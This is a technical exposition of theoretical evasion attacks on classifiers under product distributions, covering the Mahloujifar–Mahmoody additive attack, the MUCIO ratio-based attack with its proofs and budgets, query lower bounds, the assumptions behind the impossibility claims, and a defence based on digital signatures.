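A real attacker has only estimates, and small errors can add up over the n coordinates, so Mahloujifar and Mahmoody require every estimate to be accurate to within ε/(20n) or better. A coordinate may also have too many possible values to try them all, for example if it is a real number written to many digits. The attacker then samples values from the coordinate's own distribution and uses the best of them. The sample may miss better values, but these are together so improbable that xᵢ itself is unlikely to be one of them. The proof therefore still controls the changes at coordinates where the attacker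 keeps xᵢ.

With these allowances, they prove the following. For every product distribution and every set S of probability at least ε, the attack ends in S with probability at least 1 − δ, and the average number of coordinates it changes is at most

b = (2/ε)·√(n·ln(2/δ)).

The threshold is λ = ε/(1.9·√(n·ln(2/δ))), slightly smaller than in the exact version. The attacker needs only a sampler and a membership oracle.

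The running time is at most of order n¹²·ℓ/(εδ)⁵, where ℓ is the number of bits needed to write one coordinate. This is polynomial but far from practical. For n = 10,000, the factor n¹² alone is 10⁴⁸. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, estimating a single partial expectation to the accuracy the proof requires takes about 27 quadrillion random completions. The theorem matters because it settles the question of hardness in the sense cryptographers use. If inputs follow a product distribution and the error rate stays constant as n grows, a defender cannot make nearby errors infeasible to find. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody called their results "strong barriers" to such defences in the 2018 preprint and "some barriers" in the version published in 2019.

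The budget b is an average over inputs, so the attacker may need more changes for some of them. By Markov's inequality, the attacker exceeds ten times the average budget on at most a tenth of inputs. Approximate nearest-neighbour search has a stricter standard, which the online attack can fail badly: for every query that has a close point, it must return one that is comparably close. In the example with 10,000 bits, a string with 5,100 ones is already in S, at distance zero, but the attack would still force its first 430 or so bits to 1. The attacker can avoid the waste in this case by asking the oracle about x before starting.

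### Where the guarantee runs out

The existence bound of √(n·ln(1/(εδ))) depends on ε only through a logarithm. The new attack's budget is proportional to 1/ε, so it grows much faster as the classifier becomes more accurate. The table compares the two for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01.

| Initial error ε | Attack's average budget | Existence bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 921 | 230 |
| 0.05 | about 9,200 | 276 |
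| 0.01 | about 46,000 | 303 |

The columns are not exactly comparable, because the existence bound covers all but 1% of inputs while the attack's budget is an average, but they clearly grow at different rates. At an error rate of 1%, the attack's budget is more than four times the number of coordinates. An attacker could do better by ignoring x, drawing random points until one is in S, and submitting that point. This takes about 100 draws on average and changes at most n coordinates.

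For fair bits, the guarantee is of little use even when S has probability 5%. Two unrelated strings differ in about half of their positions, so replacing x with a random member of S takes only about 5,000 changes, fewer than the 9,200 in the table. In practice, the attack needed only about 215 changes to reach a partial expectation above 99% when S was the set of strings with at least 5,083 ones. The guaranteed number is far larger because it must hold for every set of probability 5% and every product distribution, and because the proof allows for the worst case at each stage.

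The dependence on 1/ε comes from measuring gains and losses as differences. Etesami and colleagues point out that when ε is very small, the attack may keep a value that reduces the partial expectation to zero. For example, suppose ε is 0.005, λ is 0.01, and S contains only points whose first coordinate, a fair bit, is 1. Setting this bit to 1 raises the partial expectation to 0.01, and setting it to 0 lowers it to zero. Both changes are 0.005, below the threshold, so the attacker keeps whatever value x has. Half of the time that value is 0, and no later replacement can bring the point into S, although changing the first bit would have prevented this.

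A smaller threshold avoids the problem but raises the budget. λ has to be of order ε/√n so that as many as n small changes can't add up to a loss of ε. The bound on replacements, about 1/λ, is then of order √n/ε. When ε falls to about 1/√n, the bound reaches n, and the guarantee is no better than replacing the whole input. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is below n only when the error rate is above 4.6%.

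Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's theorem on evasion attacks gives a budget that is a vanishing fraction of n when δ is 1/n^k for some fixed k and ε shrinks more slowly than (log n)/√n. (A remark elsewhere in the paper reverses the inequalities for this range.) If ε shrinks no faster than one over a power of log n, the budget remains of order √n up to logarithmic factors.

The paper summarizes the result as an attack that raises the error rate from 1% to 99%, which is correct for a fixed initial error rate of 1% when the dimension n is high enough. The budget is then about 460·√n coordinates, which is less than n only when n is above about 212,000. With 100 million coordinates, the budget is 4.6% of them.

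The limit matters less to an attacker who only wants to change the classifier's prediction. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that their algorithm, combined with earlier arguments about concentration, also gives attacks of this kind. S can then be the set of inputs the classifier labels "spam", and a membership query requires only the classifier's answer. If half of all inputs receive that label, ε is 0.5. For 10,000 coordinates, the average budget is then 921, regardless of the classifier's accuracy. But the altered message may really be spam, in which case the classifier has made no error.

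For actual errors, the theorem left out a wide range of accurate classifiers. Concentration of measure guarantees nearby errors even when ε is almost exponentially small in n, while the efficient attack needed ε above roughly 1/√n. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody asked how small ε could be for a polynomial-time attacker, and Etesami and colleagues answered in 2019 with an attack that compares partial expectations by their ratio.

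## 2019: an efficient attack that matches the existence bound

In July 2019, Etesami and colleagues gave a polynomial-time attack that changes at most a constant factor more coordinates than the existence bound allows. For every product distribution and every set S of probability at least ε, their algorithm moves all but a fraction δ of points into S by changing

O(√(n · ln(1/(εδ))))

coordinates, and its running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. They call it MUCIO, short for "MUltiplicative Conditional Influence Optimizer". Like the additive attack of 2018, it goes through the coordinates in order and needs only a sampler and a membership oracle. The main difference is that MUCIO compares partial expectations by their ratio, whereas the additive attack compared them by their difference.

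The new theorem covers every non-negligible initial error, including the range below 1/√n that the additive attack could not reach. Many realistic classifiers have errors in that range. As Etesami and colleagues point out, standard learning algorithms can achieve an error that shrinks like a power of 1/m, where m is the number of training examples.

### Ratios instead of differences

As before, pᵢ is the partial expectation after the attacker has settled the first i coordinates, so p₀ = ε and pₙ is either 0 or 1. MUCIO has a threshold λ and applies these rules at coordinate i:

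1. If some value would multiply the partial expectation by at least e^λ, use the value that raises it most, whatever xᵢ is.
2. If no value would do that, but xᵢ would multiply the partial expectation by e^(−λ) or less, replace xᵢ with the value that gives the highest partial expectation.
3. If neither condition holds, keep xᵢ.

For small λ, e^λ is about 1 + λ, so a threshold of 0.02 means a relative change of about 2%.

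An example with three fair bits shows the difference between the two attacks. Let S contain only the string 111, so ε = 1/8, and suppose the additive attack uses a threshold of 0.2. Setting the first bit to 1 would raise the partial expectation from 0.125 to 0.25, and setting it to 0 would lower it to zero. Both changes are below the threshold, so the attacker keeps the bit. If it is 0, the attack fails. If it is 1, setting each remaining bit to 1 raises the partial expectation by more than 0.2, so the attacker sets both to 1 and succeeds. The attack therefore succeeds half of the time.

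Suppose MUCIO attacks the same set with e^λ = 1.5. Setting each of the three bits to 1 in turn doubles the partial expectation, so every bit passes the threshold. The attacker therefore sets all three to 1 and always ends in S, after 1.5 changes on average.

The attack also works for values of e^λ other than 1.5. If e^λ were 3, doubling the partial expectation would not be enough to trigger the gain rule, but a drawn 0 would reduce the partial expectation to zero, so the loss rule would replace that 0. For any set and any λ, a value that reduces the partial expectation to zero triggers a replacement, and the best available value never lowers the partial expectation. An attacker who knows the partial expectations exactly therefore never reaches zero. Since pₙ must be 0 or 1, it is 1, and the attack always ends in S.

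The additive attack would also succeed on the three bits with a threshold of 0.1, but a small fixed threshold becomes wasteful as the partial expectation grows. To protect a partial expectation that starts at ε, the additive attack must react to changes of order ε/√n, and it still reacts to them after the partial expectation has reached 50%, when a loss of that size hardly matters. MUCIO's threshold, measured as a difference, is about λ·pᵢ₋₁, so it grows with the partial expectation.

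On the 10,000 fair bits, MUCIO makes far fewer changes than the additive attack. S is again the set of strings with at least 5,083 ones, which has probability of about 5%. The analysis below sets λ at 0.0245 for this case, so the gain rule requires an increase of about 2.5%. Setting the first bit to 1 raises the partial expectation by only 2.1%, so MUCIO keeps the bit, whereas the additive attack forced roughly the first 430 bits to 1. MUCIO turns zeros into ones only after too many zeros have come up, or when so few bits remain that each one matters more. By a rough calculation, it makes about 100 changes on average. The additive attack made about 215 in its first phase alone, and the average distance from a random string to S is about 84.

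### The average number of changes

The proof of the average bound tracks ln(1/pᵢ), which measures on a logarithmic scale how far the attacker is from success. This quantity starts at ln(1/ε) and ends at ln(1) = 0, so it always falls by ln(1/ε) in total. Etesami and colleagues show that each replacement lowers it by at least λ and that the other steps undo little of this decrease.

When the gain rule applies, the partial expectation rises by a factor of at least e^λ, so ln(1/pᵢ) falls by at least λ.

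At any other coordinate, let R be the factor by which xᵢ would multiply the partial expectation. R averages 1 over a random xᵢ, and it never exceeds e^λ, because otherwise the gain rule would have applied. But ln R averages less than zero whenever R varies. If R is equally likely to be 1.01 or 0.99, for example, the average of ln R is about −0.00005, because the logarithm loses slightly more from a 1% fall than it gains from a 1% rise. Keeping coordinates therefore makes the attacker drift slightly away from S on the logarithmic scale.

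Hoeffding's lemma limits this drift. By the lemma, if a random quantity Y always lies in an interval of length ℓ and has average s, then the average of e^Y is at most exp(s + ℓ²/8). Let R′ be the larger of R and e^(−λ). Then ln R′ lies between −λ and λ, an interval of length 2λ, so the average of R′ is at most exp(s + λ²/2), where s is the average of ln R′. But R′ is never smaller than R, so its average is at least 1, and therefore s is at least −λ²/2.

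If the attacker keeps xᵢ, the partial expectation changes by exactly the factor R′. If the loss rule applies, R′ equals e^(−λ), but the attacker substitutes a value whose factor is at least 1, which is better by at least λ on the logarithmic scale. The average fall in ln(1/pᵢ) at this coordinate is therefore at least

λ · (probability of a replacement) − λ²/2.

The same inequality holds when the gain rule applies. Adding it up over all n coordinates gives

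ln(1/ε) ≥ λ · (average number of replacements) − nλ²/2,

and so the average number of replacements is at most

ln(1/ε)/λ + nλ/2.

A large λ makes the first term small, because each replacement then achieves more. A small λ makes the second term small, because the attacker then loses less at the coordinates it keeps. The best compromise is λ = √(2·ln(1/ε)/n), which makes the two terms equal and gives an average of at most

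√(2n · ln(1/ε)).

For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, λ is 0.0245 and the bound is about 245 changes, compared with about 9,200 for the additive attack.

The improvement comes from working on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from ε to 1 is only ln(1/ε). The additive attack has to go from ε to 1 in steps proportional to ε. Reducing the error rate from 5% to one in a million raises MUCIO's average bound from 245 to 526.

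### A budget for almost every input

An average of 245 changes could hide some inputs that need thousands. To limit these, Etesami and colleagues prove that the probability of k or more replacements is at most

exp(nλ² − kλ)/ε,

leaving aside errors in estimating the partial expectations. They prove it by induction on n. An equivalent argument uses the quantity

Mᵢ = exp(λKᵢ − iλ²)/pᵢ,

where Kᵢ is the number of replacements among the first i coordinates. It combines the replacements already made with how far the attacker still is from S, and on average it never increases from one coordinate to the next.

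When the gain rule applies, the extra replacement multiplies the numerator by e^λ, but pᵢ grows by at least the same factor, so Mᵢ does not increase. At other coordinates, the replacement count and the partial expectation together multiply Mᵢ by at most 1/R′. If the attacker keeps xᵢ, this factor is exactly 1/R′. If the loss rule applies, the replacement contributes e^λ, which also equals 1/R′. By Hoeffding's lemma applied to −ln R′, the average of 1/R′ is at most exp(−s + λ²/2). Since s is at least −λ²/2, this bound is at most exp(λ²), which the term −iλ² in the definition of Mᵢ cancels.

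M starts at 1/ε, so its expected final value is at most 1/ε. Since pₙ = 1 at the end, the final value is exp(λK − nλ²), where K is the total number of replacements. By Markov's inequality, the probability that K is at least k is at most the bound above.

Setting the bound equal to δ and solving for k gives k = nλ + ln(1/(εδ))/λ. The best threshold is now λ = √(ln(1/(εδ))/n), and the budget becomes

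b = 2·√(n · ln(1/(εδ))).

An attacker who gives up after b replacements fails on at most a fraction δ of inputs. For n = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the budget b is about 551 replacements, compared with 276 under the existence bound.

The factor of two is the same for every n, ε and δ. It also appears in the averages, since the existence proof bounds the average distance from a random point to S by √(n·ln(1/ε)/2), half of MUCIO's average bound. The table gives the figures for n = 10,000. The second and third columns are average numbers of changes, and the last two are budgets that suffice for 99% of inputs.

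| Initial error ε | Additive attack, average | MUCIO, average | MUCIO, 99% of inputs | Existence bound, 99% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 921 | 118 | 460 | 230 |
| 0.05 | about 9,200 | 245 | 551 | 276 |
| 0.01 | about 46,000 | 303 | 607 | 303 |
| 0.0001 | about 4.6 million | 429 | 743 | 372 |

The July 2019 version of the paper contains a slip at this point. Its theorem has the logarithm of 1/(εδ), which is the sum of ln(1/ε) and ln(1/δ), but the budget it prints near the end of the proof is

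√(2n · ln(8/δ) · ln(2/ε)),

which multiplies the two logarithms. For the example above, this gives 702 changes, more than necessary. If ε and δ are both 1/n, the printed budget grows like √n·ln n, while the theorem promises √(n·ln n). In other cases the printed budget is too small for the proof. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the tail bound only guarantees a failure rate below about 1.9%. The theorem itself is unaffected, because the tail bound yields it once λ and the budget take the values derived above.

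### Partial expectations too small to estimate

The argument so far applies to an attacker who knows every partial expectation. A real attacker estimates them from random completions, as in the additive attack, but comparing ratios requires more accurate estimates. An error of 0.0005 in an estimate of 0.001 may be small enough for measuring differences, but it is 50% of the estimate, and MUCIO has to detect relative changes of 2 or 3%.

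If the partial expectation is p, estimating it with relative error below γ takes on the order of 1/(γ²p) random completions, times a logarithmic factor. This is polynomial when p is 1/n³. But if p were 10⁻³⁰, the attacker would almost certainly never see a completion in S, so it could not tell whether one value of a coordinate was twice as good as another.

The three rules don't prevent the partial expectation from becoming this small. The attacker keeps any value that multiplies the partial expectation by slightly more than e^(−λ), and this could happen at every coordinate. With n = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.0245, it could in principle fall below 10⁻¹⁰⁷ before the last coordinate.

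Etesami and colleagues therefore add an abort rule, under which the attacker leaves all the remaining coordinates unchanged if the partial expectation falls to ε·e^(−τ) or below, for a suitable τ. (As printed, the rule tests the drawn value before the attacker can replace it, so an attack on S = {111} would abort whenever the first bit came up 0. The proof avoids this by testing the coordinates after the attacker has settled them.) A drawn value that would make the partial expectation tiny causes no difficulty by itself, because the attacker only needs to detect that the expectation would fall far below its current level, and the loss rule then replaces the value.

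The attack rarely aborts because the partial expectation falls far only after many unfavorable draws. Replacements never lower it, so only the coordinates the attacker keeps can. Each kept coordinate changes the logarithm of the partial expectation by at most λ in either direction, and by at least −λ²/2 on average. Over all n coordinates, the average drift is therefore at worst −nλ²/2, and the random fluctuations around it are typically of size λ√n or less. With the value of λ that minimizes the average, the drift is at worst −ln(1/ε) and the fluctuations are about √(2·ln(1/ε)). In the example, these are −3.0 and 2.4.

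By Azuma's inequality, the probability of ever aborting is at most

n · exp(−(τ − nλ²/2)²/(2nλ²)),

apart from a small allowance for estimation error. The factor n is there because the attacker could abort at any of the n coordinates. To keep this below δ/2, Etesami and colleagues choose

τ = ln(1/ε) + 2·√(ln(2n/δ) · ln(1/ε)).

For the example with δ = 0.01, τ is about 16.2. The attacker gives up only if the logarithm falls beyond its worst average drift by more than five times the typical fluctuation. The abort threshold is a partial expectation of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which the attacker can still estimate by sampling random completions.

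The theorem requires the abort threshold ε·e^(−τ) to be at least one over a polynomial. Because 2√(ab) ≤ a + b for nonnegative a and b, the threshold is at least ε³δ/(2n), so the attacker can estimate every partial expectation above it in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

As with the additive attack, the polynomial running time is far too large for practical use. The proof requires a relative accuracy of δ/(24n²), which is about 4 × 10⁻¹² in the example. At the abort threshold, a single estimate with that accuracy would take more than 10³¹ random completions.

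### Coordinates with different costs

Some coordinates may be harder to change than others. A loan applicant, for example, can change the stated purpose of the loan more easily than a recorded income. Etesami and colleagues use a weight αᵢ to represent how hard coordinate i is to change, and they measure the distance between two points by the total weight of the coordinates in which they differ. They scale the weights so that their squares add up to n, as they do when every weight is 1.

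The algorithm changes only in its thresholds, which become e^(λαᵢ) and e^(−λαᵢ) at coordinate i. The attacker therefore needs a larger gain to change a coordinate with a larger weight αᵢ. Suppose half of the coordinates have weight 1.4 and the other half have weight 0.2, which satisfies the scaling. With λ = 0.0245, the gain rule requires an increase of about 3.5% at a coordinate of weight 1.4 and 0.5% at one of weight 0.2.

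The proof hardly changes either. Replacing coordinate i now reduces ln(1/pᵢ) by at least λ times its cost αᵢ, and keeping the coordinate increases it by at most λ²αᵢ²/2 on average. Since the squares of the costs add up to n, the total drift is at most nλ²/2, as before. The average total cost is therefore at most √(2n·ln(1/ε)), and a total cost of 2·√(n·ln(1/(εδ))) is still enough for all but a fraction δ of inputs. An average total cost of 245 would cover about 175 changes that cost 1.4 each, or about 1,220 that cost 0.2 each.

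The proof also works when αᵢ depends on the coordinates before i, because the attack doesn't need the threshold until it reaches coordinate i.

### Sequences whose coordinates depend on each other

MUCIO's guarantee also extends to sequences that are not drawn from a product distribution, but the attacker then needs more power. In this setting, a random process produces the coordinates one at a time, and the distribution of each depends on those before it. The attacker may override a value as it appears, and the process then continues from the altered history. Etesami and colleagues prove that the attacker can bring the sequence into S with probability at least 1 − δ using O(√(n·ln(1/(εδ)))) overrides. The attacker needs a sampler that can draw the next value after any history.

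The proof carries over to dependent processes because it uses only the fact that R averages 1 when the next value is a fresh draw given the settled coordinates. In a dependent process, the next value is such a draw only if the process reacts to the attacker's changes.

As an extreme example, suppose the first of 10,000 bits is a fair coin flip and every later bit copies the one before it, so that the sequence is either all zeros or all ones. If S contains only the sequence of all ones, ε is 1/2. An attacker who can override bits as they are generated needs at most one override, because changing the first bit to 1 makes all the later bits 1 too. But an attacker who receives a finished sequence of zeros has to change all 10,000 bits to reach S. The existence bound also fails for finished sequences here, because half of the probability lies at distance 10,000 from S.

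The extension is therefore useful against protocols in which parties respond to earlier messages, but it does not give an attack on finished photographs or recordings.

### Moving a function to its average

Many concentration results concern the value of a function rather than the distance to a set. One is McDiarmid's inequality, the bounded differences inequality from the existence proof. It limits how far f(x) is likely to be from its average η if changing coordinate i changes f(x) by at most αᵢ. Etesami and colleagues use MUCIO to prove an algorithmic version, in which the attacker changes a few coordinates of x to bring f(x) almost to η.

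For simple functions, it is easy to find which changes bring f close to its average. If f is the number of ones in a random bit string, the attacker turns ones into zeros until f reaches its average. Finding the changes is harder when f is the length of the longest common subsequence of two random texts, which is the largest number of letters that appear in both texts in the same order, not necessarily next to each other. Changing one letter changes this length by at most 1, and a computer can find the length quickly, but it isn't obvious which letters to change.

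The algorithm's target set S contains every point with f(x) ≤ η + t·a, where a is the square root of the sum of the αᵢ² and t is a small positive number. By McDiarmid's inequality, a random point lies outside S with probability at most exp(−2t²), so S has probability at least 1 − exp(−2t²), which is about 2t² when t is small. This is non-negligible as long as t is at least one over a polynomial, so MUCIO finds a nearby point y in S.

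If coordinate i has weight αᵢ, the total weight of the changed coordinates is of order a·√(ln(1/(tδ))), and f changes by no more than this total. An attacker that does not know η can estimate it by averaging f over many random points.

Suppose that every αᵢ is 1 and the attacker wants f(y) to be at most η + 1/2. Then a = √n and t = 1/(2√n), so S may have a probability of only about 1/(2n), which is 0.00005 for n = 10,000. The additive attack gives no useful guarantee for a set that small, but MUCIO's bound on the average number of changes is about 445.

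The attacker can also keep f from falling too far below the average η. Suppose f(x) is above η but f(y) is more than 1 below it. The attacker restores the original values one at a time. Each restoration changes f by at most 1, so at some point f comes within 1 of η, and the attacker stops there. For an input that starts below the average, the same method works with −f in place of f.

The result also gives evidence of concentration. When MUCIO turns x into a point y whose value is near η, the number of changes is an upper limit on how far f(x) was above the average. Etesami and colleagues compare their work with algorithms for the Lovász local lemma, which proves that some object avoids a long list of bad events. Robin Moser showed in 2009 how to find such an object efficiently. According to Etesami and colleagues, an earlier algorithmic study of concentration, Impagliazzo and Kabanets's *Constructive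 Proofs of Concentration Bounds* (2010), looked for evidence that concentration fails, whereas MUCIO finds the nearby point that exists when concentration holds.

### Costs that depend on the whole input

In MUCIO's weighted version, the cost of changing coordinate i may depend only on earlier coordinates. A stronger theorem of Talagrand lets the costs depend on all of x. Its usual statement relies on the convex distance from x to S, which *On Dimension-dependent concentration for convex Lipschitz functions in product spaces* (2021) defines as

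max over a, min over y in S, of Σ aᵢ · 1[xᵢ ≠ yᵢ].

Here a ranges over all lists of costs whose squares sum to 1, and the indicator 1[xᵢ ≠ yᵢ] is 1 if x and y differ in coordinate i and 0 otherwise. The maximum comes first, so if the convex distance is small, S contains a point close to x even if someone chooses the costs after seeing x.

Talagrand proved that under any product distribution, the convex distance to S is at least t with probability at most exp(−t²/4)/ε. Setting this bound equal to δ gives t = 2·√(ln(1/(εδ))). If the squared costs sum to n instead of 1, the distance becomes 2·√(n·ln(1/(εδ))), which is exactly MUCIO's budget, though the two results allow different costs.

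The difference is large for some functions. Take 10,000 independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and let f be the length of the longest increasing subsequence, meaning the largest set of numbers that increase from left to right. Typically, f is just under 200. Changing one number changes f by at most 1, so McDiarmid's inequality gives each of the 10,000 coordinates a weight of 1, and the square root of the sum of the squared weights is 100. But to shorten the longest increasing subsequence of a particular x, an attacker has to change some of its roughly 200 members. Talagrand's theorem allows a weight of 1 for each of these and 0 for all other coordinates. The square root is then about 14, so the resulting bound is about seven times smaller.

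An algorithmic version would take x and a list of costs that may depend on all of x, and efficiently find a point of S at a small total cost. Etesami and colleagues say that their proof does not achieve this, and they leave open whether it is possible. The obstacle is that MUCIO's analysis requires the thresholds at coordinate i to be fixed before the attacker sees xᵢ, because only then does R average 1. In the example, whether a number belongs to the longest increasing subsequence depends on the numbers that come after it. An evasion attacker has the whole input from the start, but if it used that knowledge to set the thresholds, xᵢ would no longer count as a fresh draw in the proof.

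Another description of the convex distance suggests what such an algorithm might have to do. Each y in S gives a vector with a 1 in every coordinate where x and y differ and a 0 elsewhere. *Four Talagrand inequalities under the same umbrella* (2019) explains that the convex distance is the Euclidean distance from the origin to the convex hull of these vectors, the set of all their weighted averages. Each weighted average corresponds to a way of choosing y at random, and its entries are the probabilities that each coordinate changes. A small convex distance therefore means that some way of choosing y at random from S spreads the changes widely enough that the squares of these probabilities have a small sum.

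MUCIO's guarantee limits the number of changes but doesn't ensure that they are spread out. If MUCIO always changed the same 500 coordinates of a given x, the squared probabilities of changing each coordinate would add up to 500. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, Talagrand's theorem shows that for 99% of inputs, some way of choosing y at random keeps this sum to about 30.

*New Algorithmic Directions in Optimal Transport and Applications for Product Spaces* (Beigi, Etesami and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient algorithmic version of a different Talagrand inequality, his transport inequality for Gaussian distributions. In transport, an algorithm receives a random point from one distribution and must turn it into a random point from another at a low average cost. The result leads to an attack under Euclidean distance.

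Their main theorem starts from any product distribution, but as stated it does not supply the missing result. It requires the cost, or a fixed power of it, to be a sum of n terms, where the i-th term depends only on the old and new values of coordinate i. The cost of changing a number in the longest increasing subsequence depends on all the other numbers, so it does not meet this requirement.

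## 2019: which queries, access and assumptions the attack needs

MUCIO estimates a partial expectation by querying random completions. On fair bits, a typical completion differs from x in about half of its positions, even though the attacker wants a point within a few hundred changes of x. Etesami and colleagues proved that an attacker without prior knowledge of S cannot avoid such distant queries, because searching only near x can take more than polynomially many queries.

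### Why nearby queries fail

Their theorem concerns an attacker who receives a random n-bit string x and lists candidates, each within b bit flips of x, before seeing any of the oracle's answers. The attacker succeeds if at least one candidate is in S. If b is at most n^(1−γ) for some constant γ > 0, and the attacker may fail on a fraction δ < 1/2 of inputs, then no list of polynomial length works for every set S of probability 1/2.

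The proof defines S using a secret random string a of n bits. S contains every string that agrees with a in at least half of its positions. This is a half-space, the part of the cube on one side of a flat cut, and its probability is at least 1/2. The number of agreements between x and a has a standard deviation of √n/2. So for any δ below 1/2, there is a constant c such that, for large n, x is at least c√n agreements short of S with probability greater than δ.

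Flipping a bit of x that disagrees with a gains one agreement, and flipping any other bit loses one. Because the attacker drew up the list without knowing a, the gains and losses for each candidate behave like at most b fair coin flips. By Hoeffding's inequality, they add up to a net gain of c√n with probability at most

exp(−c²n/(2b)).

The probability that a list of q candidates makes up the shortfall is at most q times the probability that a single candidate does, so q must be at least of order exp(c²n/(2b)) to bring the failure rate down to δ. When b is of order √n, this bound is exponential in √n. Etesami and colleagues first reduce the list to independent candidates, but this direct count leads to the same conclusion. The theorem holds for any constants with ε + δ < 1. If the sum is 1 or more, the attacker can return x unchanged, because x is already in S with probability ε, which is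 at least 1 − δ.

With 10,000 bits, let S contain the strings that agree with a secret string a in at least 5,083 positions, which is about 5% of all strings. If x agrees with a in exactly 5,000 positions, 83 flips are enough to reach S if they all fall on disagreements. An attacker who flips 100 positions without knowing a needs at least 92 of them to be disagreements. For any such choice of up to 100 flips, the probability of gaining 83 agreements is below 10⁻¹⁸, so even a billion choices together have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching S.

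The theorem covers only attackers who fix their list of queries in advance, but Etesami and colleagues show that adapting to the oracle's answers does not help an attacker who queries only points within distance b of x. Such an attacker can stop at the first queried point found to be in S, because that point is close enough to be the output. Until then every answer is "no", so the attacker can work out in advance which queries would follow an unbroken series of "no" answers and list exactly those.

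Queries far from x can help the attacker, even if they are fixed in advance. In the 10,000-bit example, suppose the attacker queries half a million random strings. About 25,000 of them are in S, and each bit of such a string matches a with a probability of about 51%. Taking the majority bit at each position across these strings recovers more than 99.9% of a, so the attacker then knows which bits of x to flip. This works because S has a simple form. MUCIO works for every S, but it also uses points far from x to find which small changes to x matter.

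These lower bounds apply to black-box attackers. An attacker who can read the classifier's parameters might find the information they need there and make no queries.

### What the impossibility claim assumes

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody concluded from their attack that computational hardness cannot protect a classifier, and MUCIO extended this conclusion to smaller error rates. Because the attack is black-box, hiding a classifier's parameters or making its gradients useless does not help, nor does knowing the input distribution exactly. But the conclusion depends on several assumptions, and a defence may work if one of them does not hold.

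The input distribution must be a product distribution that the attacker can sample. An attacker with a large collection of past inputs can do this easily by taking each coordinate of a new input from a different stored one. If the coordinates are independent, the result follows the right distribution. Pixels in a photograph are not independent, so the same procedure would produce static. Etesami and colleagues state that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice, and later researchers measured how far image data departs from the attacks' assumptions.

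The attack needs the initial error to be non-negligible. Many learning algorithms leave an error of that size, but some simple rules can be learned exactly. Suppose the true rule outputs 1 when five particular bits out of 10,000 all equal 1. A learner can start with a list of all 10,000 bits and delete every bit that is 0 in some example labelled 1. After 20 examples labelled 1, which take about 640 random examples on average to collect, the chance that any unnecessary bit remains is below 1%. The resulting classifier therefore usually has no errors for an attacker to exploit.

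The attack requires Hamming distance, which counts changed coordinates but doesn't limit the size of each change. If coordinates lie between 0 and 1, the 551 changes that MUCIO allows for n = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 could move a point a Euclidean distance of 23, while two random points in the cube are only about 41 apart. Under the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single coordinate, replacing one 0 with a 1 already produces the maximum possible distance.

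An attack can stay within its budget and still visibly change the input. Theorists call a budget of order √n small because it is a vanishing fraction of n as n grows. The 551 changes are 5.5% of 10,000 coordinates, and the corresponding figure for a million coordinates is about 0.55%. In a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, 551 arbitrary pixel values would be visible as speckle. The theorem does not cover photographs, however. It covers product distributions, in which coordinates are independent, so a replaced value cannot look out of place beside its neighbours. Someone who sees only the altered input could at most notice unusual totals, such as a few too many ones.

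### Queries to the true labelling

The attacker also has to query the true labelling c. For many tasks, only a person can provide true labels. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that c may be infeasible to compute even when the inputs are easy to sample.

The attack needs many labels even in simple cases. When S is the set of strings with at least 5,083 ones, an attacker needs roughly 400,000 labelled completions to tell which value of the first bit is better. Repeating this for all 10,000 coordinates takes about 4 billion labels, which would take a person more than 120 years at one label per second without a break. Labels are easier to get when a program can determine them, for instance by running a file in isolation to see whether it does damage.

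A prediction-change attack needs no true labels, and Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that the attacker can also choose the new label. If h gives that label to one input in ten, MUCIO needs at most about 215 changes on average for n = 10,000.

When an attack on a photograph changes the prediction, the new prediction is usually wrong. This is much less certain under a product distribution, because concentration applies to the true labelling c as well as to the classifier h. If each true label has non-negligible probability, almost every input lies within order √(n·ln n) changes of an input with a different true label. A prediction-change attack with a budget of that size may therefore change the true label too, making the new prediction correct.

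Such an attack does not need true labels if the attacker does not care whether the new prediction is correct, as when an applicant wants a loan approved on any grounds, or if the attacker has some other reason to know that the changes preserve the true label. Without such a reason, a spammer who needs the altered message to remain spam must also check that the completions are spam, which again requires the true labelling.

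### What polynomial time means in practice

The guaranteed running times of the additive attack and MUCIO are far too long for any computer to complete. The figure of 4 billion labels above is much smaller because it allows for only the accuracy that example needs. The theorems don't determine how many queries a well-designed attack would need against realistic classifiers.

The polynomial bounds limit how much a defender gains by making inputs longer. Because the bound for the additive attack grows like n¹², doubling the input length n multiplies it by at most 4,096 if everything else stays the same. By comparison, lengthening an encryption key from 128 to 256 bits multiplies the work of trying every key by about 3 × 10³⁸, which is why cryptographers can keep attackers out with little extra computation.

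The theorems do not rule out a classifier that forces every attacker to make n⁵ queries, which is 10²⁰ when n = 10,000. They also do not apply to a service that limits each customer to a thousand queries, because the attacker then lacks the access that the proofs assume.

### A classifier protected by digital signatures

Computational hardness can protect a classifier when the coordinates of its inputs depend on each other. Garg and colleagues, including Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, proved this by constructing such a problem from digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret signing key can compute a short string σ, the signature, for any message, and anyone with the matching verification key can check it. No polynomial-time attacker without the signing key can produce a valid signature for a new message, except with negligible probability.

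The construction starts from any classification problem and any classifier h for it, however vulnerable. Each input of the new problem comes about as follows:

1. Draw an input x with its label y from the original problem.
2. Generate a fresh pair of keys and sign x, which gives σ.
3. Encode the verification key with an error-correcting code, so that anyone can still recover the key after an attacker has changed a constant fraction of the encoded bits.
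4. Output x, σ and the encoded key together, with the label y, and discard the signing key.

The new classifier decodes the verification key and checks the signature. If σ is valid for x, the classifier outputs h(x). Otherwise, it outputs a symbol that means "tampered". The attacker knows y and wins by making the classifier output a wrong label. The attack fails if the classifier outputs the "tampered" symbol on an altered input.

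For example, suppose the signature has 512 bits and the encoded key has 100,000 bits, and the code can correct errors in up to 5,000 of the key's bits. Suppose h is wrong on 1% of inputs, but 100 changes to x are enough to fool it on 99% of them. An attacker with unlimited computing power can make those 100 changes, then try every possible signature until one is valid for the altered x. This attack needs at most 612 changes and succeeds on 99% of inputs.

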